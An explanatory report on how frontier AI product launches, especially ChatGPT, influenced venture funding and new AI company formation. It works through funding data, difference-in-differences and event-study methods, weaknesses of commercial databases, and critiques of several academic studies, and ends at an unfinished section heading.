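# How frontier AI product launches shape investment and entry by new AI companies

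## How a product launch can lead to new companies

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the most capable AI systems, which people in the industry call frontier AI. When one of these companies releases a product that draws wide attention, venture investors and would-be founders often turn to the same field within weeks. A few of the new companies are model developers, which train large AI models of their own. Far more are application companies, which build products on models that somebody else trained. It is hard to tell how many of these companies exist because of the launch, since the investors and founders may already have been moving into the field. Much of the research concerns ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

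OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. It released the chatbot as a free "research preview", so quietly that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). Staff who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users within five days. By 12 December, Brian Ascher of the venture capital firm Venrock saw a "virtually endless" number of uses for generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request (Sraders, *A.I. tools like ChatGPT are exploding on the internet*, 2022). The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December (ITIF, *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's*, 2023) and 100 million monthly users in January (Reuters, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing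 user base*, 2023). Google reportedly declared an internal "code red", and venture firms rushed to buy shares that OpenAI's staff and founders were selling (Kahn, *The inside story of ChatGPT*, 2023).

### Capability, launch and attention

It is easy to treat 30 November 2022 as the day the technology arrived, but most of it was months older. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as an adapted version of a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. The adaptation used the same methods as an earlier model, InstructGPT, with slight changes in how the company collected its data: people ranked the model's answers, and the model learned from the rankings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later recalled that outside developers had been able to build on the underlying model for about ten months, and that he had half expected one of them to make a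 chatbot. (OpenAI's own rules had for a long time barred most interesting uses of chatbots, which may be part of why nobody did.)

The capability existed in early 2022, ChatGPT launched publicly in November, and the attention followed over the next two months. The amount of attention had no obvious relation to the size of the technical step. According to Kahn, early testers had been lukewarm because they did not know what to talk to the chatbot about, and Altman said he would have expected about a tenth of the hype. Months later, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said "we don't know" what had driven it, in remarks that Futurism reprinted.

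To identify what a launch causes, we have to separate the effect of the model's capability from the effect of the attention the launch attracts. For example, an engineer who started a company in mid-2022 because she had tried the model was responding to its capability, while one who started in February 2023 because investors were asking about chatbots was responding to the attention. A developer that holds back a finished product delays the attention, at least until a rival releases something similar, but the capability still exists.

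### How startups raise money

A young company with no profits can rarely borrow, so it sells shares, usually to venture capital firms. These firms expect most of their investments to fail and look for one or two large successes to make up the losses. The company sells shares in rounds. A seed round typically pays for a first version of the product, a Series A follows once there is some evidence that customers want it, and later rounds (Series B, Series C and onward) pay for growth. The amounts vary widely. The World Economic Forum (2023) listed a $1 million seed round for Prof Jim, which makes textbooks with AI; a $50 million Series C for Runway, a video-editing company; and a $125 million Series A for Jasper, which produces marketing copy. Jasper's round was much larger than usual. The median Series A in the United States was $17.4 million over the first nine months of 2026, according to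 Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026).

Each funding round sets a valuation, which is the price of the whole company implied by the price of the new shares. Investors distinguish the value before the new cash arrives (pre-money) from the value after it (post-money). If a company with a pre-money valuation of $40 million raises $10 million, its post-money valuation is $50 million and the new investors own a fifth of it. A company's valuation can be much larger than the cash it has raised. The *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) lists Anthropic's last known post-money valuation in mid-2026 as $965 billion and the total it had raised as $124.3 billion.

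"A boom in AI startups" can mean that investors put in more money, that more companies receive money, or that people found more companies. These can move in opposite directions. In the first quarter of 2026, the money invested in Series A rounds worldwide rose 28% while the number of deals fell 12%, according to Startup Genome's *State of the Global Startup Economy*. AI companies' share of venture money has also grown faster than their share of deals. They had about 20% of both before ChatGPT, but 53% of the money and 32% of the deals by the third quarter of 2025, according to WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Megadeals Fuel Venture Capital Rebound* (2025).

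Neither figure measures how many companies are founded. Researchers need registers of new businesses for that, since most new businesses never approach a venture capital firm. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) begins with US applications for an employer identification number, the tax number a business needs before it can pay staff. These data are available almost in real time, but an application only shows intent, so the Census Bureau has to use a statistical model to predict how many applicants will open a business.

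### Five channels from a launch to a new company

The most obvious way a product launch can lead to new companies is by proving demand. Nobody can be sure before a launch that customers want a product, and a popular one shows other companies that they do, at the launching company's expense. Sarah Nagy founded Seek AI, which lets people without technical training query a database in everyday language. In The Star's *ChatGPT sparks AI 'gold rush' in Silicon Valley* (2023), she says that customer interest rose so fast after ChatGPT launched that her small firm could hardly keep up.

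Investors also watch one another, either because they find a young technology hard to judge and treat others' interest as information, or because they fear missing out. Aakrit Prasad had run AptEdge, a customer-service software company, since 2019. He told Dowd (2023), in *It's been a tough year to raise VC*, that when he raised a seed round in 2023, investors did not even want to meet founders whose products lacked generative AI. His own product relied mainly on older machine-learning systems, and he called the generative part "the last mile". Investors' interest in generative AI can therefore move money toward a company whose business has not changed much.

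Cheaper tools affect founders more than investors. Once an AI developer rents out access to its model, startups no longer have to train their own. Wayne Hu of the venture firm SignalFire claimed that any developer could now build something impressive on top of ChatGPT in a weekend, according to The Star. Bena and colleagues point out that the same tools also help companies whose products have nothing to do with AI, since founders can use them for coding, marketing and customer support. Founders who need fewer staff may also need less outside money. Cheaper tools could therefore increase the number of new firms while doing little for venture funding, or even reducing the need for it.

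Even before ChatGPT, researchers could leave large AI companies to found their own. The founders of Cohere, one of the companies in Kahn's (2023) survey of the field, had worked at Google, for example. A famous launch may make investors willing to pay for a team's expertise earlier. Dowd reported that Mistral AI, a French model developer, raised more than $100 million four weeks after its founding, when it presumably had very little to sell.

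Rivals and governments may also respond to the launch. Google and the Chinese company Baidu announced their own chatbots, Bard and Ernie, about three months after ChatGPT launched, according to Analytics India Magazine. An established company can also respond by investing in a newcomer. In early 2023, for example, Google invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of about 10%. Similarly, a government that does not want to depend on foreign models could subsidize a domestic developer.

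### Two forces that work against entry

A launch also strengthens the company behind it. American startups raised a record $267.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which OpenAI took $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and Elon Musk's xAI $20 billion, according to GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026). Those three companies raised nearly two thirds of the total. Bena and colleagues give a reason to expect this concentration among model developers: frontier systems require so much data, computing equipment and specialised staff that size is an advantage. But not every dollar that goes to OpenAI is one that a seed-stage company lost, because the investors who can invest several billion dollars at once are mostly not the ones who fund three people and a prototype. Competition for researchers and computing equipment may hurt newcomers more directly.

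A new product can also make a startup redundant. Jasper, which sold written content produced with OpenAI's technology, raised $125 million in October 2022. About a month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone could use to draft an advertising campaign for free. Companies that build applications on another company's model are the most exposed, because their supplier can become their competitor. Measuring this harm requires counting closures and funding rounds that never happened, as well as new companies.

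### What would have happened anyway

Estimating how much investment a launch caused requires comparing actual funding and entry with what would have occurred without the launch. Nobody can observe the latter, and for ChatGPT the period just before the launch is a poor substitute because investors were already funding generative AI heavily. They put $4.8 billion into 262 generative AI deals in 2021 and $4.5 billion into 269 deals in 2022, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Stretching the AI startup boom* (2023), and ChatGPT was on the market for only the last month of that period. The NZ Herald wrote that investors' enthusiasm "reached new heights" in December 2022, which implies that it was already high.

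Excitement about generative AI may have been a cause of the launch as well as a result of it. According to a Forbes report that Willison quotes, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn but changed its mind in November, after its alternatives had failed to catch on internally and while tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion were drawing people into the field. The rest of the technology sector was also in a slump, which would have reduced funding whatever OpenAI did. Comparing the periods before and after the launch could therefore exaggerate its effect or hide part of it.

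*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) contains a simple example of such a comparison. It concerns "one-shot" ventures, those that post no update in the twelve months after they first appear, and the equation is

OneShot = α + β × Post + ε

where OneShot is 1 for such a venture and 0 for any other, Post is 1 for ventures that appeared after ChatGPT and 0 for earlier ones, and ε stands for chance variation. The number β is then just the share of one-shot ventures after the launch minus the share before it. Whatever else changed at the end of 2022, interest rates and layoffs included, goes into β along with ChatGPT.

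A launch may also cause investors to make deals in 2023 that they would otherwise have made in 2025. In a study that stops after a year, this pull-forward will look like new investment. A longer series can help distinguish the two, because if the launch only moved investment forward, funding should later fall below its previous trend.

Difference-in-differences is the standard way to do better. The researcher finds a comparison group that the launch should have affected much less, and subtracts its change from the change in the affected group. Studies of new firms often compare industries with high exposure to generative AI, where the technology can do more of the work, to industries with low exposure. The example below uses invented numbers of new firms per quarter.

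| | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-exposure industries | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Low-exposure industries | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +25 |

The estimated effect of the launch is (130 − 100) − (55 − 50) = 25 new firms. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 30 new firms in the high-exposure industries to the launch, but the low-exposure industries, where the launch should have mattered little, also grew by 5. The estimate assumes that without the launch both groups would have changed by the same number of firms, which economists call parallel trends. The result is different if both groups would have grown by the same percentage instead. The low-exposure industries grew by 10%, and the same growth would have brought the high-exposure industries to 110 firms without the launch, making the effect 20 firms.

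The method also fails when the launch affects the comparison group. Suppose an investor takes $10 million that was meant for a biotechnology startup and gives it to a chatbot startup. AI funding rises by $10 million and other funding falls by $10 million, so the difference-in-differences estimate is $20 million, even though total funding has not changed. Economists call this shift crowding out, and it is a particular danger in venture capital, where the same funds choose between AI and other investments.

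Researchers often follow these comparisons over time in an "event study", a term with two meanings. In finance, an event study measures how far a share's return in the few days around an announcement differs from the return expected given the market's movement. Share prices react fast, but only listed companies have them, so this method misses startups. In research on entry, an event study uses counts of firms or deals, usually by quarter, with a separate estimate for each quarter before and after the launch. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) tracks new firms in China this way, with the last quarter of 2022 as quarter zero. If the estimates before the launch are close to zero, the two groups were moving together and the comparison is more believable. However, quarterly counts cannot easily separate the effects of events that are close together, such as the release of Stable Diffusion three months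 before ChatGPT.

### Why safety enters the question

A launch can change who develops AI and how much investors spend on it. ChatGPT's launch also changed how companies already in the field behaved. Before it, Google, Meta and other large companies had been reluctant to release generative systems to the wider public, partly because the systems often produced toxic output, the NZ Herald reported. Afterwards, Microsoft and Google rushed out projects they had held back over fears that the technology was not ready, according to The Star.

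The safety issues that a new company raises depend on its type. An application company that rents a model gets whatever safeguards the model's developer has built in, though it can still use the model carelessly. A new model developer has to decide for itself which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if it finds them. Some developers publish their rules for this in documents called safety frameworks, but one company's framework does not bind another. Investing ten billion dollars in an existing developer funds more work under that company's current rules, good or bad, while splitting the same sum among ten new model developers means that ten more companies make these decisions.

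## ChatGPT and venture funding

Venture funding was shrinking when OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to WIPO, investors put more than $210 billion into startups worldwide in the last quarter of 2021 and only about $80 billion two years later. AI companies were an early exception. Carta sells software that startups use to track who owns their shares, so it has records of the rounds its customers raise. Using these records, Dowd reported that AI startups raised $754 million in Series A rounds in the first quarter of 2023, 58% more than in the previous quarter. Series A funding for other startups on Carta fell 54%, to just under $2.1 billion. The table includes late 2022 figures calculated from these percentages.

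| Series A funding on Carta | Q4 2022 | Q1 2023 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI startups | about $0.48 billion | $0.75 billion | 1.58 |
| Other startups | about $4.5 billion | about $2.1 billion | 0.46 |
| All startups | about $5.0 billion | about $2.8 billion | 0.57 |

AI's share of this money rose from 10% to 27% in three months. Jeff Laretto, a lawyer at Cooley who advises technology companies, told Dowd that some very young AI companies could "raise money like it's early 2021" while nearly everyone else struggled.

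The same split appeared worldwide later that year. McBride (2023), in *AI hype sends funding for the sector’s startups soaring to $17.9 billion*, used data from PitchBook, which tracks private investments. AI companies raised $17.9 billion in the third quarter of 2023, 27% more than a year earlier, while funding for all startups, including AI, fell 31% to $73 billion. These figures imply that non-AI startups raised about 40% less. However, much of the AI total came from a few large deals, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the total was still lower than two years earlier.

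### How much of the gap ChatGPT explains

We can treat the Carta figures as a difference-in-differences, with other startups as the comparison group. AI startups raised much less to begin with, so it makes more sense to compare ratios than dollars. Dividing the AI startups' ratio of 1.58 by the other startups' 0.46 gives about 3.4. If funding for AI startups would have fallen 54% without ChatGPT, as it did for other startups, they would have raised about $220 million, and the launch more than tripled that amount.

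Logarithms show where the 3.4 comes from, because they turn the division into a subtraction:

ln(1.58) − ln(0.46) = 0.457 + 0.777 = 1.234

The rise in AI funding contributes 0.457 to the Carta estimate, and the fall in funding for other startups, the comparison group, contributes 0.777, or about 63% of the total. The PitchBook figures give a smaller factor, about 2.1, with about two thirds of it coming from the fall in other funding. The Carta estimate is implausible when converted to dollars. AI startups gained about $0.3 billion and the others lost about $2.4 billion, which would put the effect of ChatGPT at $2.7 billion, more than three times what AI startups raised that quarter.

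A fall in the comparison group does not bias the estimate if the same slump would have hit AI startups equally hard without ChatGPT, but that is doubtful. The US Federal Reserve had raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to almost 5% by March 2023, which made safe bonds more attractive than shares in companies that might earn a profit in ten years. Investors were cutting back in most fields before ChatGPT, yet they put nearly as much into generative AI in 2022 as in 2021. AI startups would probably have done better than other startups in early 2023 even without the launch. If their funding would have held steady, the effect of the launch is only the 58% rise.

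Silicon Valley Bank, which held deposits for a large share of American startups and lent to many of them, failed on 10 March 2023. Signature Bank failed two days later. The failures came three weeks before the end of the quarter, so they can explain only part of the fall. They could still have widened the gap, since a startup with several eager investors could close its round during a bank run more easily than one that had to persuade a single hesitant investor.

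Some of the money may also have moved from other startups to AI startups. Total Series A funding fell by 43%. If ChatGPT only changed who received that funding, and both groups would otherwise have fallen by 43%, AI startups would have raised about $270 million without the launch. Investors would then have moved about $480 million to them from other startups, and the launch would have multiplied AI funding by 2.8 instead of 3.4. This shift would explain only about a fifth of what the other startups lost. Interest rates and the rest of the slump would explain most of the fall.

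The estimate therefore runs from about 1.6 to 3.4, depending on an assumption that cannot be tested with the Carta data. The sums are also small enough for single deals to matter. One Series A as large as Jasper's $125 million round, which came before ChatGPT, would make up a quarter of all AI Series A funding on Carta in the last three months of 2022.

### Funding for startups that use the technology

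A much larger study looks at a different group of companies. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, all of which existed before ChatGPT. They did not sort these startups by whether they sold AI. Instead, they measured how much of each startup's work generative AI could do. They took the mix of occupations at each startup from its employees' LinkedIn profiles in the three months before the launch, and used existing scores for the share of each occupation's tasks that the technology could take over. A startup's exposure is the average score of its staff:

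Eᵢ = Σₒ sᵢₒ × Eₒ

where sᵢₒ is the share of startup i's staff who work in occupation o, and Eₒ is the score of that occupation. If half of a startup's staff work in a job that scores 0.6 and the other half in one that scores 0.2, its exposure is 0.4, which is close to the median.

They then estimated, quarter by quarter from mid-2021 to mid-2025,

Yᵢₜ = β × Eᵢ × Postₜ + fixed effects + controls + ε

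where Y is an outcome such as raising a venture round, and Post again marks the period after ChatGPT's launch. The fixed effects are separate constants for each startup, and for each industry and each state in each quarter. They remove anything that hit a whole industry or state at once, as a rise in interest rates might. The number β is then the extra change for a fully exposed startup compared with one that has no exposure.

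The chance of raising a venture round rose by 1.66 percentage points for fully exposed startups, a 21% increase from the average of 7.94% before the launch. But hardly any startups have full exposure or none. Exposure is 0.25 at the 10th percentile and 0.50 at the 90th, so the estimated difference between startups at those two levels is a quarter as large, or about 5%.

The other funding results look bigger and are less certain. Gupta and colleagues report a 59% increase in the chance of a late-stage round (Series C or later), but such rounds are rare, and without controls for a startup's earlier size and growth the estimate drops to 14% and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Their 50% increase in total money raised passes only the weakest of the usual tests of statistical significance. The study is also still a working paper. (Its text gives the average exposure as 31%, while its summary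 table has 39%.)

The more exposed startups also cut staff, by about 8% for full exposure, yet they raised more money. Gupta and colleagues think productivity explains this, because the exposed startups became more likely to have high sales per employee, and investors like companies that grow without hiring.

This result provides little evidence about the rush into AI companies in 2023. The study compares startups in the same industry and quarter, so if investors moved a billion dollars from biotechnology to chatbots, the fixed effects would absorb the move. The result instead measures the effect of cheaper tools on companies that could use them.

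The second half of the study covers 15,830 first funding rounds between 2020 and 2024 and 8,208 venture firms, which Gupta and colleagues grouped by whether their earlier investments were in highly exposed markets. After the launch, highly exposed investors' average first round shrank by about 12% relative to other investors', and the number of first rounds they funded grew by about 7%. The total they invested did not change measurably. Exposed investors seem to have spread about the same money over more startups, which fits what Laretto was hearing in 2023: "You have to place a lot of bets." The smaller rounds may also partly reflect the 2021 boom, which falls in the period before the launch. If software investors paid the most inflated prices then, their first rounds would have shrunk even without ChatGPT.

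Evidence on whether generative AI tools help startups raise money is mixed. *Generative AI and Firm-level Productivity* (2024) studies the release of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, and reports that software startups reached their first funding about 20% sooner than comparable startups. *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools*, by Impink and Wright, matches software startups that used generative AI to develop their products with similar ones that did not. The users raised 15% less, and the gap was largest in markets with many other users. However, startups that aimed at broad markets and adopted the technology within six months of its release raised 30% more. Founders choose whether to adopt the technology, so part of these differences may reflect the kinds of founders who adopted it.

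### The two theses

Two student theses test whether ChatGPT brought more money to AI companies in particular, a question raised by the Carta figures. Both are weak evidence because they have not been peer reviewed and need a comparison group of non-AI startups unaffected by ChatGPT, which is hard to find.

*AI as a Signal* (Cogliati, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, compares startup funding after two events: the invention in 2017 of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and the launch of ChatGPT. Cogliati applied difference-in-differences to a large sample of startups and found no broad rise in AI funding after the transformer but a clear rise after ChatGPT, mostly in later rounds. He argues that few investors could judge the transformer when it appeared, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT. Praveen Akkiraju of the venture firm Insight Partners made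 a similar point when he told McBride that ChatGPT was like the web, which brought the internet into general use years after engineers had built it.

If this is right, investors responded more to the attention a launch attracts than to the underlying capability. But the comparison is only suggestive, because attention was one of several differences. The transformer was introduced five years earlier, in a different investment climate, and as a research paper with no product attached.

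*The Effects of Generative AI on Venture Capital Investment Decisions* (Hentschel, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, seems to find the opposite, but only because its summary uses a figure from the wrong line of the table. The thesis covers German deals from 2013 to May 2024, including 635 in AI companies. Its summary gives a 34% fall in the average size of AI deals after ChatGPT, but this is the before-and-after change for companies that have nothing to do with AI. The difference-in-differences estimate, which measures the extra change for AI companies, is +0.09 in logarithms with a standard error of 0.12. That corresponds to a range of −13% to +38%, so it is unclear whether AI deals grew or shrank relative to other deals.

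Hentschel also found that the monthly number of AI deals in Germany was 87% higher after ChatGPT than the average since 2013, but the number of other deals was more than three times its own average. The division from the Carta example would then imply that ChatGPT cut the number of German AI deals by about 42%, which is not credible. The comparison doesn't adjust for growth over the previous ten years, and the rise outside AI may partly reflect better record-keeping by Preqin, which supplied the data.

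| Study | Affected group | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Startups whose staff do exposed work | Chance of a venture round | +5% (10th to 90th percentile of exposure) |
| Gupta and colleagues | Investors in exposed markets | First rounds | 12% smaller, 7% more of them |
| *Generative AI and Firm-level Productivity* | Software startups after Copilot | Time to first funding | −20% |
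| Impink and Wright | Startups that develop products with generative AI | Money raised | −15%, but +30% for early users in broad markets |
| Cogliati | AI startups | Funding | Higher, mostly in later rounds |
| Hentschel | German AI companies | Average deal size | No clear difference |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. Suppose investors give ten AI startups $5 million each before a launch and sixteen startups $4 million each after it. The average deal falls by 20%, the number of deals rises by 60% and total funding rises by 28%. A researcher could report any of the three as "the effect on funding". The rest of the disagreement comes mainly from studying different groups of companies. A launch can have different effects on a law-software company whose staff do work that ChatGPT can affect, a company that builds its product with ChatGPT and a company that trains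 chatbots.

I put the most weight on the result for exposed investors, since it fits both the smaller rounds and the larger number of investments. I put the least weight on any estimate of how much funding ChatGPT added.

### What funding databases can and cannot tell

All of these studies depend on funding data from private companies, whose totals differ. For the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $159 billion of venture funding worldwide, according to the National Law Review. The accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion. CB Insights, another data company, counted $187.2 billion, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). The CB Insights total is 18% higher than Crunchbase's.

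Most of this gap comes from how many deals each company includes. Crunchbase counted about 6,000 startups and CB Insights about 6,900 deals, with an average of around $27 million in both cases. The two companies also define venture funding differently. CB Insights' list of the largest European rounds that quarter included $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club. Gupta and colleagues found 116,869 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021 in Crunchbase but only 40,794 in PitchBook, and about a quarter of PitchBook's startups were missing from Crunchbase. Growth rates are more reliable than levels if they come from a single database. Crunchbase and CB Insights both reported that funding that quarter was up 53% from the year before.

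Late reporting is a bigger problem for deal counts. Data companies learn of many small rounds months after they close, then add them to the quarter in which they closed. WIPO, which uses PitchBook's data, therefore includes an estimate of deals not yet reported. Its count of 9,358 deals for the third quarter of 2025 included an estimated 1,779 such deals, while its count for the fourth quarter of 2024 included only 266. The third-quarter count was down 3.8% from a year earlier, but would have been down 22% without the estimate.

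CB Insights' figures show the same pattern. Its first count for the second quarter of 2026 was 7,086 deals worth $212.9 billion, according to National Law Review's *Beyond the Headlines*. The quarterly changes that Kommersant printed in October imply about 8,000 deals worth $220 billion. In about three months, the number of deals had grown by 13% but the money by only 3%. CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1’26* (2026) put first-quarter funding at $286 billion, and later additions raised that by about 2%. Billion-dollar rounds are reported immediately, but a $500,000 round can take a year to surface, so the newest quarter will always look more concentrated than it was.

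Deals recorded in a database may still lack a disclosed amount. Hentschel had to drop 2,153 of his initial 10,649 European AI deals because their amounts were undisclosed. CB Insights reports an average AI round of $91.3 million for the first nine months of 2026, but dividing its AI funding total by its number of AI deals gives about $60 million. The likely explanation is that about a third of the deals had no published amount and CB Insights left them out of the average.

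The "AI" label also changes over time. Silicon Valley Bank's *State of the Markets* (2026) classifies two in five "AI" companies as "AI washing", or claiming more AI than they have. Relabelling distorts both sides of a difference-in-differences comparison, because a company that starts calling itself an AI company moves its funding from the comparison group to the affected group. Not every company relabels itself. The founder of Kong, a software company that was adding AI features in 2023, told McBride that this did not make it an AI company.

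Categories can also overlap. In the second quarter of 2026, funding for CB Insights' five leading categories, which included chatbot developers, coding agents and legal agents, added up to more than all venture funding that quarter. CB Insights must have counted some large rounds in more than one category.

Finally, the database usually dates a deal later than the decision to invest, because investors and founders negotiate for weeks or months before a round closes and may announce it later still. Hentschel points out that many deals dated December 2022 began before anyone outside OpenAI had used ChatGPT. Some Series A rounds on Carta in early 2023 also did, so even the first quarter after the launch is a poor measure of how it affected investors' decisions.

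### AI funding up to late 2026

AI's share of venture money kept rising, from 32% in the third quarter of 2024 to 53% a year later, by WIPO's count. The agency's 2026 figures, as reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku. Polski rynek VC schłodzony*, show a rise from 27% at the end of 2022 to 77% in the first half of 2026. The starting share was about 20% in the earlier figures. The difference may be due to a different period, or to companies that were labeled as AI companies only later.

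AI companies raised a record $108 billion in 2024, according to CB Insights data reported in Crowdfund Insider's *AI Funding On Track To Double 2024's Record Total Of $108B* (2025). In the first nine months of 2026 they raised $495.5 billion, 2.8 times as much as in the same months of 2025, while the number of AI deals fell 21%, to about 8,200.

A few companies account for much of this. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in those nine months, according to Kommersant, together 46% of all AI funding. Excluding them lowers AI's share of venture funding from 71% to 57%, but the other AI companies still raised about 1.5 times what all AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had raised a year earlier. A handful of deals can change AI's share considerably. In the third quarter, when OpenAI raised only $10 billion, AI received 55% of venture money, down from 77% in the first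 half, according to CB Insights.

The number of AI deals probably fell by less than the recorded 21%. If CB Insights misses recent deals at the rate WIPO allowed for in 2025, it had not yet recorded about 11% of deals from the first nine months of 2026, and the actual fall was about 12%. WIPO's own estimate of the fall in 2025 also shrank. In November 2025 it expected 40,000 venture deals of all kinds for the year, 5% fewer than in 2024, but it later counted 43,500, a fall of 1.4%. That was still the fourth yearly fall in a row, from a peak of nearly 59,000.

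The direction of the trend also varies by region. Help Net Security reports that the number of rounds from seed to Series E in the United States has grown each year since 2024. However, the roughly 4,700 rounds in the first nine months of 2026 were little more than half the number in the same period of 2021.

Record funding is therefore not evidence that a record number of companies entered the market. The two companies that took nearly half of the AI money in 2026 both existed before ChatGPT, OpenAI since 2015 and Anthropic since 2021. Across all fields, 299 rounds of at least $100 million made up about 80% of venture funding in the third quarter of 2026, and the other 6,600 or so deals totalled $38 billion. Investors could double total funding by writing larger cheques to the companies that raised those large rounds, even if nobody founded a new one. A falling number of deals is not evidence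 of falling entry either, because the count includes later rounds as well as first ones and leaves out companies without venture money.

The long series also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the AI funding of 2026. Funding has not dipped since the launch, as it would have if investors had only made their planned investments sooner. But many other launches followed ChatGPT, AI companies' revenues grew, and larger models needed more computing equipment, and any of these could have raised funding enough to hide a dip.

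### Designing a sound funding study

Researchers could avoid most of these problems, though not cheaply. A convincing study of how launches affect funding would go roughly like this.

1. Choose many launches by a rule written down before looking at the funding data, such as every new flagship model or consumer product from the largest developers. Researchers study ChatGPT because it became famous, and a list of famous launches leaves out those that nobody noticed. A sample of 94,789 startups is large, but it still contains only one ChatGPT.

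2. Sort startups into affected and comparison groups by what they did before the launch, and ignore what they call themselves afterwards. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, show a way to do this. They used descriptions of startups to place each one near others in a similar business, then tracked investment around startups that other companies had bought and around similar ones that had stayed independent. The same method would work with launches in place of acquisitions.

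3. Allow for the time a deal takes. The researcher should set aside rounds from the first few months after each launch, or report them separately, and should wait about a year before counting deals so that late reports can arrive.

4. Run the same analysis on placebo dates, when nothing was launched. For example, a researcher could pretend that ChatGPT came out in November 2021 and use only data from before the real launch. If the method finds a large "effect" there too, AI and other startups were already moving apart.

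5. Report the number of deals as well as the dollars, with first rounds separate from later ones. A launch that brings in newcomers should show up in first rounds, while one that mainly strengthens established companies should show up in later rounds.

6. Give every dollar result with and without the largest rounds, using the same cutoff before and after the launch. Dropping OpenAI from 2026 but keeping it in 2025 would make growth look too slow.

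7. Check whether the money was new. Researchers can follow the same investors across AI and other fields and see whether their total spending rose or only changed direction. Gupta and colleagues came closest to this with their exposed investors, who made more first investments after ChatGPT without measurably spending more on them.

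## ChatGPT and the number of new firms

A launch could lead to thousands of new firms without changing the funding data. Business registers would record these firms, but also ones unrelated to AI, such as restaurants and cleaning companies. The studies so far all find that more firms appeared where generative AI was more useful, but their estimates of how many more differ. None can easily separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other changes at the end of 2022.

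### Following the gap quarter by quarter

Most of the entry studies include an event study by quarter or year, which is a regression of this form:

Yᵢₜ = Σₖ βₖ × Highᵢ × Dₖₜ + αᵢ + λₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the number of new firms in industry or place i in quarter t, and Highᵢ is 1 for the high-exposure group and 0 for the rest. Dₖₜ is 1 if quarter t comes k quarters after the launch (k is negative before it) and 0 otherwise. The fixed effect αᵢ is a constant for each industry or place, and λₜ is a constant for each quarter. The sum leaves out one reference quarter, usually k = −1, the last one before the launch. Each βₖ is the gap between the two groups in quarter k minus the gap in the reference quarter. The numbers below are invented.

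| Quarter (k) | High exposure | Low exposure | Gap | βₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 41 | 21 | 20 | 0 |
| −1 | 42 | 22 | 20 | reference |
| 0 | 44 | 23 | 21 | +1 |
| 1 | 49 | 24 | 25 | +5 |
| 2 | 54 | 25 | 29 | +9 |

Both groups were growing before the launch, but the gap between them was not, so the +9 in quarter 2 looks like an effect of the launch. If the gap in quarter −2 had been 16, it would already have been growing by 4 firms a quarter, and at that pace it would have reached 32 by quarter 2 without the launch. The observed gap of 29 would then suggest that the launch reduced entry. This is why researchers want the coefficients before the launch to be flat and close to zero.

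Flat coefficients before the launch show only that the groups moved together until then. Something else may have affected one group at the time of the launch, and noisy data can hide a real trend. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues plot their coefficients with 99% confidence intervals, which are wider than the usual 95%. Wider intervals are more likely to include zero, which makes the test for an effect after the launch stricter but the check for an earlier trend more lenient.

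### New firms in the United States

Bena and colleagues compared American industries whose workers do many tasks that people bring to AI systems with industries whose workers do few. They used the Census Bureau's monthly counts of business applications, which divide the economy into only about 20 broad sectors, and Data Axle, a commercial business directory that records each firm's founding year, location and staff. With Data Axle, they could compare 286 narrower industries.

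| Outcome | Source | Extra growth in high-exposure industries |
|---|---|---|
| All business applications | Census, monthly | about 4% |
| Applications from corporations | Census, monthly | about 6% |
| Applications projected to lead to an employer within two years | Census, monthly | about 6% |
| New single-location firms | Data Axle, yearly | about 24% |

The paper's headline figure of 20% more startups comes from Data Axle. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 47%, so the two sources do not contradict each other. The regression gives every industry the same weight, regardless of how many new firms it has. The median industry-year in Data Axle has seven new firms, and more than a fifth of industry-years have none.

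Bena and colleagues also take the logarithm of one plus the number of firms. Going from zero firms to one therefore adds 0.69 to the outcome, as much as going from 99 to 199. The chance of having any new firm rose 11 percentage points more in exposed industries than in others. Even if each industry behind that change gained only one firm, together they would contribute about 0.08 of the total estimate of 0.21. The 24% is the change in a typical industry, which can be much larger than the growth in the total number of firms.

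Data Axle also seems to miss most new firms. The averages in the paper imply a sample of about 18,000 new firms a year, while the Census Bureau projected that more than 300,000 applicants a year would start hiring within four quarters. If software startups enter the directory sooner than other firms because they have websites from the first day, part of the recent rise in exposed industries is an artefact of that timing. The monthly figures of 4% to 6% are a safer guide to the number of new firms in the whole economy.

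### Exposure measured after the launch

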